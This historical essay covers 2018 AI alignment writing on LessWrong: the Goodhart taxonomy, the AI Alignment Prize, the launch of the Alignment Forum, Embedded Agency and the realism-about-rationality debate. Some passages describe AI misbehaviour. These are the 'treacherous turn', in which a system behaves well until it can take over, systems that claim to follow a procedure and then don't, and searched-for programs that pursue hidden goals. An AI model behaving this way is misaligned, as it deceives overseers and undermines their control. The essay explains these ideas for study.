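*An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* appeared on LessWrong on 20 March 2018, two days before the new site took over the old address. Demski had drawn it by hand as a presentation for Sören Elverlin's AI Safety Reading Group because he found PowerPoint boring, and Ben Pace formatted it for the site. It received 174 points, and the moderators curated it, meaning they selected it for wider attention. One person planned to print it and hand it out at work.

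The comments are better evidence of how much people learned than the points, which were affected by LessWrong's larger audience and by some users having more votes than others. Readers asked whether "true" in the drawings meant "provable", whether the method needed to know every consequence of what it had heard, and whether it still worked if a troll chose the order. Others answered them, and at least one person who had misunderstood the theorem about provable and disprovable statements worked out the mistake. Someone who had read both versions said the first was quite clear but the pictures were much more fun.

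When LessWrong users later reviewed the best posts of 2018, one praised Demski's drawings for making technical ideas accessible. Another wrote that this post and a second one by Demski had convinced them that a Bayesian approach to knowledge cannot work for an agent embedded in the world. This is an odd lesson to take from a Bayesian method that avoids trolling, but it makes more sense given how little that method can learn.

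### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Garrabrant first wrote about the idea in "The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse", posted on the IAFF by early October 2017. He described three numbered levels in abstract terms, with few examples. On 30 December he posted "Goodhart Taxonomy" on the LessWrong beta. The new post replaced the numbers with names, added a fourth type, and suggested remedies for each. He then marked the earlier post as deprecated.

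In both posts, V is the true goal and U is the proxy, the measure that someone optimises in its place.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | U = V + X, where X is noise, so a high U partly reflects a high X | Height helps in basketball, but the best player was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good |
| Extremal | U and V are correlated in ordinary cases but not where U is very large | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
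| Causal | V causes U, or something else causes both, and you raise U without raising V | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball because good players are tall |
| Adversarial | Someone with a conflicting goal W makes high values of U coincide with high values of W | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

Garrabrant considered regressional failure the mildest type and the hardest to avoid. If V and X are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, an option with U = 4 has an expected V of only 2. The option with the highest U is still the best choice, because it also has the highest expected V. But if extreme errors are far more common than extreme merit, nearly all the highest scores come from error, and selecting harder gains almost nothing. Better measures may still not close the gap entirely. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously*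 (2025) that training errors make AI models deviate from the intended objective however well people specify it.

The IAFF post illustrates extremal failure with a whole number U from 0 to 1,000 and V, the remainder when you divide U by 1,000. The two are equal unless U is 1,000, when V is 0, so anyone who picks the highest U gets the worst possible V. Garrabrant's remedy was to choose a high value of U, but not one far outside the cases in which people observed the correlation.

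Causal failure involves the same distinction as the dispute between EDT and CDT. In the notation of Demski's rule, E[V | U = u] may rise with u while E[V | do(U = u)] stays the same. Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example, and most of his human examples sounded silly to him, such as eating caviar to become rich.

His examples of adversarial failure were more serious. If a company rewards programmers for the number of lines they write, one of them can use a script to generate useless code and take the day off. Garrabrant saw the same mechanism in a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. V is always doing what people want, U is doing so during training, and W is whatever goal the system has. He had no good remedy for this.

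Readers improved the post in the comments. One supplied the first basketball examples, Garrabrant wished for a set that covered all four types, and others filled the gaps. Another reader posted a condensed version, which became the quick reference at the top of the post. Garrabrant wrote that he would like LessWrong to support this kind of collaboration directly, because he was much better at having ideas than at writing them up.

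One commenter disputed Garrabrant's use of sugar as an example of extremal failure. People evolved to like sugar when it was scarce and nourishing, and now eat too much of it. The commenter thought this was just extrapolating too far from past experience. Garrabrant replied that it counts as Goodhart's law if optimising the proxy took people outside that experience.

David Manheim, who had written about Goodhart's law before, commented that only the adversarial type resembled what Goodhart may have meant. He then wrote a paper with Garrabrant. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) divides the types further and gives simple models. For example, a planner may understand perfectly how wind speed affects power output but build so many windmills that they slow the wind. In MIRI's announcement of 27 March, *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credited Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy.

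Their model of adversarial failure is more surprising. An agent first selects for W × X, and a regulator then selects for U = V + X. If X averages zero, a high W × X does not tend to mean a high W across all options. But the regulator favours options with a high X, and among those it does. The agent can therefore use the regulator's selection to get the high W it wants.

Manheim later wrote that he and Garrabrant had left AI risk largely out of the paper, partly because they found it hard to agree on and partly to interest readers in other fields. In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a LessWrong user objected that the adversarial type was too broad and that the original law did not describe regressional failure. Manheim answered that he and Garrabrant had already acknowledged in the paper that the adversarial type was less clear than the others.

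Researchers still use the four types. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites them to distinguish harmless drift in a proxy from optimisation that targets the proxy's flaws. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) concerns AI systems that say they will follow a procedure and then don't. For example, a system may write that it will read each file individually, then read them all in one batch. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text alone whether a system had followed the procedure, so training that rewards the text cannot ensure that the system follows it.

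*The Compliance Gap* describes its theorem about this as a special case of regressional failure, in which the correlation between reward and goal breaks at the optimum. Extremal failure seems an equally good description, because in Garrabrant's regressional type a higher score still predicts a better result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation for language models, uses the taxonomy more cautiously, as an aid to designing tests and not as evidence of which mechanism caused a particular failure.

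### The AI Alignment Prize

Garrabrant posted "Goodhart Taxonomy" one day before the deadline for the first AI Alignment Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two LessWrong writers, ran the prize with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who funded it. They accepted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas. Blog posts were eligible, which surprised at least one reader.

| Round | Entries | Paid | Largest awards |
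|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | $15,000 | $5,000 to Garrabrant for "Goodhart Taxonomy" |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter; $4,000 to Garrabrant for several posts |
| April–June 2018 | 12 entrants | $10,000 | $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | $7,500 to Demski and Garrabrant for the Embedded Agency sequence; $7,500 to Alexander Turner |

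Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the planned $5,000 for the first round because the entries were so good. When someone asked whether people would have written them anyway, Garrabrant replied that "Goodhart Taxonomy" had been in his drafts folder for months, 20% written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He thought finishing it had also led to everything he had published since. Kosoy, also of MIRI, later said much the same about her essay, which won the third round. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) praised the essay as much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic.

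Both were already professional researchers, so the prize seems to have affected what they wrote up more than what they worked on. But it also reached some outsiders. One reader began putting effort into AI alignment because he or she took the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. Turner developed his winning entry for the third round in his spare time, while researching molecule design.

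Garrabrant submitted four posts for the second round and noticed that their order by karma was the exact reverse of his own ranking by importance. He wondered whether important ideas were harder to explain or whether the reversal was just chance. The judges accepted all four posts as his entry.

The winning paper in that round, by Everitt and Hutter, was 67 pages long and had been in progress before the prize. A commenter asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should reward it. Christiano answered that he wanted good alignment research to be consistently well paid. He added that if the judges rewarded only work that the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had made a difference. The commenter accepted that such pressure would do more harm than good.

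The organisers responded to the fall in entries by giving people until the end of the year to enter the fourth round, but they also limited each participant to one entry. When that round drew only ten entries, they ended the prize. Slepnev thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty. He also thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, so prestige mattered more, but prestige shrank as entries fell. One reader doubted that the decline would have continued, because fewer entries would give each entrant a better chance of winning.

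Several people said the winners had discouraged them from entering because they did not expect to match the polish of full-time researchers. One estimated that a competitive entry would take a month. Another reader defended rewarding established researchers at first, arguing that newcomers might need to see more than a year of reliable prizes before they put in the effort to compete. Others suggested paying for any entry that met a set standard, or rewarding people who mentored newcomers. Slepnev came to think that steady support for study and mentoring might help beginners more than a competition.

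Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month. Readers reminded him more than once, and one who later searched his posts could not find the write-up.

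## The AI Alignment Forum replaces MIRI's forum and opens with Embedded Agency

On 30 June 2018 Vanessa Kosoy complained on the IAFF, in *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, that many or even most researchers had started posting on LessWrong instead. She had hoped that the IAFF would eventually attract everyone who worked on AI alignment, not only the people around MIRI, and she saw this as a step in the opposite direction. She also periodically took a break from her own work to catch up on other people's research, and she found LessWrong unusable for this because it had no way to show her only the posts about alignment.

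One person replied that all the discussion should happen on LessWrong, so that people from different backgrounds could mix. Another said they had never posted on the IAFF because they assumed it was for "pages of equations", and promised to start leaving links there.

### A members' forum on top of LessWrong

Ten days later the LessWrong team announced a beta of the AI Alignment Forum, which they had been discussing with the IAFF's team for several months. They said they were replacing the IAFF because its design made it hard to maintain, it was hard to bring new researchers into, and it served only one approach to alignment when people with different approaches needed to talk to each other. The last reason was close to Kosoy's hope for the IAFF.

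Only members can post or comment on the Alignment Forum, but the software copies everything they write to LessWrong, where anyone can reply. If an outsider writes something good on LessWrong, a member can promote it to the Forum, which only administrators could do during the beta. The outsider then earns Alignment Forum karma and can vote there, but doesn't automatically gain the right to post. The Forum displays only its own karma, while LessWrong displays both scores. Researchers can therefore see how other researchers rate a post, separately from the votes of LessWrong's much larger readership.

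Some LessWrong users disliked the visible distinction between Forum members and everyone else. One hated the new "status stratification", in which only approved people got the Forum's omega symbol beside their votes, and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". Another hoped that everyone would eventually be able to create their own karma scores, making the Forum just one filter among many. A researcher later wrote that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that copying everything to LessWrong made the discussion public without making it easy to join.

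A researcher who relied heavily on LaTeX had more practical complaints. If you copied an equation, the editor permanently linked the copy to the original, so changing one also changed the other, and you found out only after saving. The IAFF had stored articles as plain text, so authors could write them in another program, paste them in, and later reuse them in papers. Habryka soon added LaTeX to LessWrong's plain-text editor, which made most of this possible again.

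Participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme spent the day of the announcement turning their ideas into blog posts. About two dozen appeared on the beta in under seven hours, including Garrabrant's post on probability and space-like separation. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts, so nobody had planned for so many, and readers complained that they couldn't digest them all. The fellows also commented on each other's work less than the organisers had hoped.

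### The launch and the end of the IAFF

The Forum opened on 29 October 2018 with 50 to 100 members from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, several other organisations and their circles of collaborators. The team planned to add members rarely and slowly. Before the launch, the team surveyed the people invited to the beta, and 34 replied. Respondents rated how often they would want to see each type of content if they saw one post a day. A score of 5 meant a third of all posts, 4 meant once every week or two, and 2 meant once every three or four months.

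| Type of post | Mean score |
|---|---|
| New theory of the kind typical of MIRI or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research of the kind typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
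| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Forecasts of general AI | 2.2 |
| Technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

Theory came out slightly ahead, but with 34 replies the gap of 0.2 means little. The replies showed more clearly that people wanted both kinds of research, which the IAFF had not offered. Most also expected to contribute as much or more because of the link with LessWrong, and only one expected to contribute less.

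In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a guest post on MIRI's blog, Habryka wrote that a core goal of the Forum was to help new people start technical research. So it opened with three introductory sequences, although its researchers had rated explanations of earlier work below new research. Garrabrant and Demski wrote one on MIRI's work, Rohin Shah of CHAI compiled one on how machines might learn human values, and Paul Christiano's covered his own approach, iterated amplification.

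The same post announced that the IAFF would close within weeks. The LessWrong team and MIRI imported its posts and forwarded its old links to the new site. The IAFF had been open to outside contributors since March 2015, more than three and a half years before the post, though Habryka wrote that MIRI had maintained it "for the past two years".

The import makes the archives misleading because they list IAFF posts under their original dates, as if LessWrong had always carried them. Kosoy's complaint about LessWrong, for example, is listed under 30 June 2018 with one point. Alexander Turner's essay "Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures" appears twice. One entry is his LessWrong post of 30 June, with 30 points, and the other is a link to it that "IAFF-User-309" posted on the IAFF a week later, with no points. Readers therefore can't tell from a post's date where it first appeared, and a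 low score may only mean that LessWrong's readers never saw the post when it was new.

### Agents inside their own world

Garrabrant and Demski's sequence, Embedded Agency, began on launch day with their hand-drawn *Embedded Agents* (2018). Demski had earlier presented the untrollable mathematician in hand-drawn form too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a later, expanded text of the whole sequence.

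"Embedded Agency" starts with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. An AIXI agent considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI itself, so the theory defines intelligence only for an agent far bigger than its world.

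Emmy is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four overlapping problems:

- **Decision theory:** how she can compare actions when her choice is just another fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can model a world that doesn't fit in her head.
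- **Robust delegation:** how she can trust a more intelligent successor, including her own future self.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

### The five-and-ten problem

The decision theory part opens with a seemingly easy choice between $5 and $10, made by an agent that cares only about money. If the agent knows that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. Calculating the expected result of taking the $5 by ordinary conditional probability then requires dividing zero by zero.

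Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that uses proofs can choose the smaller of two payouts. Their agent can take $5 or $10, receives whatever amount it takes, and knows its own source code and the code of its world. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

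The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then you can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
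3. The second half is true as well. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it.
4. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent can prove this, because it knows both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that the $10 would be worth nothing, and the proof is sound only because the agent turns it down. More thinking doesn't help, since every step of its reasoning is correct.

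Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would search for proofs about either action, shortest first, and act on the first one it found. It would take the $10 here, since the genuine proof is very short. But if the world's program is rewritten to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes in length, and the agent goes wrong again.

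Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. If it could act differently only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, it will judge the other action by what a damaged machine would do. An agent can instead take random actions at a tiny rate, like Demski's robots, and learn from the results. But suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a random theft, so the agent learns from its experiments that stealing pays, even though it would never get the job if it stole as a matter of policy.

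One reader suggested a weaker logic, in which a false statement doesn't imply everything. Another objected that no real agent could be certain of its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an account of what people do when they imagine an action they know they won't take, and they argued that even this simple case shows that nobody has one. They were not predicting that machines would leave $10 bills on the table. This seems a fair reply to the second reader, but it doesn't answer the first, because a different logic might be part of the missing account. People around MIRI were also looking for solutions, as the title "EDT Solves 5-and-10 With Conditional Oracles" in MIRI's launch-day newsletter shows.

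### From keeping secrets to building successors

Updateless reasoning solves many of the other puzzles in this part. In one of them, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high and says 1, so she loses $1 on high cards and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she always loses 25 cents, so an updateless Alice hides even a low card.

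But Alice can choose her policy in advance only if she foresees everything that might happen. Emmy can't do this, because she can't represent the true state of her world. Bayesian reasoning still limits how badly she predicts. If she gives a hypothesis a starting weight of 1/1,024, her predictions will never do worse than that hypothesis by more than 10 bits in total, even if all her hypotheses are false. But in that case her beliefs may swing back and forth for ever, and she may be badly wrong about what causes what. Sometimes no accurate model is possible, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and then build something else.

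"Embedded Agency" also says that an agent can't hold a complete model of itself. A reader pointed out that fractals contain exact miniatures of themselves. Someone else replied that this works only for infinite objects, and a real computer's memory is finite.

If Emmy builds a more intelligent successor, she has to give it a goal, and all four of Garrabrant's types of Goodhart failure can then occur. One partial remedy is a "quantilizer", an agent that chooses at random from the actions that score highest on its measure within a trusted set of ordinary actions. If the measure's average error over that set is at most 0.02 and the agent chooses from the top 10%, it overestimates its choice by at most 0.02 / 0.1, or 0.2, on average, even if all the error lies in that top 10%. Demski and Garrabrant were not satisfied with this, because it is unclear where the trusted set would come from, and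 a quantilizer has no particular reason to build a successor that is also a quantilizer.

The last part is about searches that find solutions nobody designed. If you search through enough programs for one that does a task well, you may find one that pursues a goal of its own and does the task only while doing so serves that goal. Testing can't rule this out. Suppose you want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length print 1s for an extremely long time and then print a 0. To be sure yours isn't one of them, you would have to watch it for a time that grows with the program's length faster than any computable function. Soares and Fallenstein had justified the whole agenda by pointing to the limits of testing, and this example puts that argument into mathematical form.

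Embedded Agency covered mostly old problems, and in a comment on the first post Garrabrant called it "basically a refactoring" of the agent foundations agenda. MIRI had presented the same problems as a list of things it would be useful to understand about aligning AI, and he and Demski now presented them as one mystery. He compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He said the other researchers started from a plan, looked for its flaws and tried to fix them, while his group tried to build understanding until the problem looked easier. He thought this made the work more likely to help if advanced AI was a long way off.

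### Realism about rationality

A month before the launch, Richard Ngo had questioned whether there was a theory of this kind to find. He used "realism about rationality" to describe the mindset of thinking that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation, but biologists have no simple formula for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, even though the concept is essential to biology. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness because it is messy in humans, animals and neural networks, and he connected this view to his doubts about agent foundations.

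Several people rejected the comparison. One critic replied that fitness is well defined in terms of an organism's expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely model evolution mathematically. A theory of intelligence in general could likewise be simple even though every brain is complicated. Someone whom Ngo had persuaded answered with the example of matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, the known methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are more complicated still. If better algorithms are generally more complicated, the best forms of intelligence may not have a simple description.

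Demski thought the essay attacked a straw man. He doubted that being strongly anti-realist about rationality would much change his view of MIRI's research. Shah replied that the research made sense only if MIRI could learn more about ideal agents, if that would help people build AI systems they understood better, and if it would happen in time to matter. Alternatively, Shah suggested, Demski might think current methods so likely to fail that he saw no other way to reduce the risk. Demski said this last possibility was closest to his view. He agreed that there was more to learn and partly agreed that it would help, but he was not confident that it would come in time.

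This exchange is more useful than the one about momentum because it shows that the disagreement was largely about the alternatives to agent foundations. Someone could accept all of Ngo's points about messy brains and still work on agent foundations because they were pessimistic about every other approach. The reference page *Something like realism about rationality* notes that people even disagree about what the disagreement is. Ngo later wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised.

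### The vote, and MIRI's later course

*Embedded Agents* came first in LessWrong users' vote on the best posts of 2018. One reviewer called it the friendliest existing explanation of MIRI's agenda, and another said the sequence was the first thing that made them feel they understood MIRI's research. The vote shows that the new presentation worked for LessWrong's readers, who were already more sympathetic to MIRI than most people in AI, but it doesn't show whether the research would succeed.

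In November 2018, within weeks of the Forum's launch, MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default. In his discussion with Demski, Shah suggested a reason that would fit this policy, which was that a real understanding of rationality might make AI systems more capable as well as safer, and could even lead directly to a design for general AI. Despite the policy, the agent foundations researchers Demski and Garrabrant went on to expand and publish Embedded Agency.

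Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking only for himself, later called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with a great deal of good research. But MIRI turned to outreach and policy because, Kosoy says in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, people there came to believe advanced AI was too close for the theory to be ready in time. Garrabrant had made the work conditional on having enough time in 2018. Kosoy expects somewhat more time than they do, and thinks that regulation, if it succeeds in delaying dangerous AI, only provides more time. She still considers theoretical foundations the most important use of that time.
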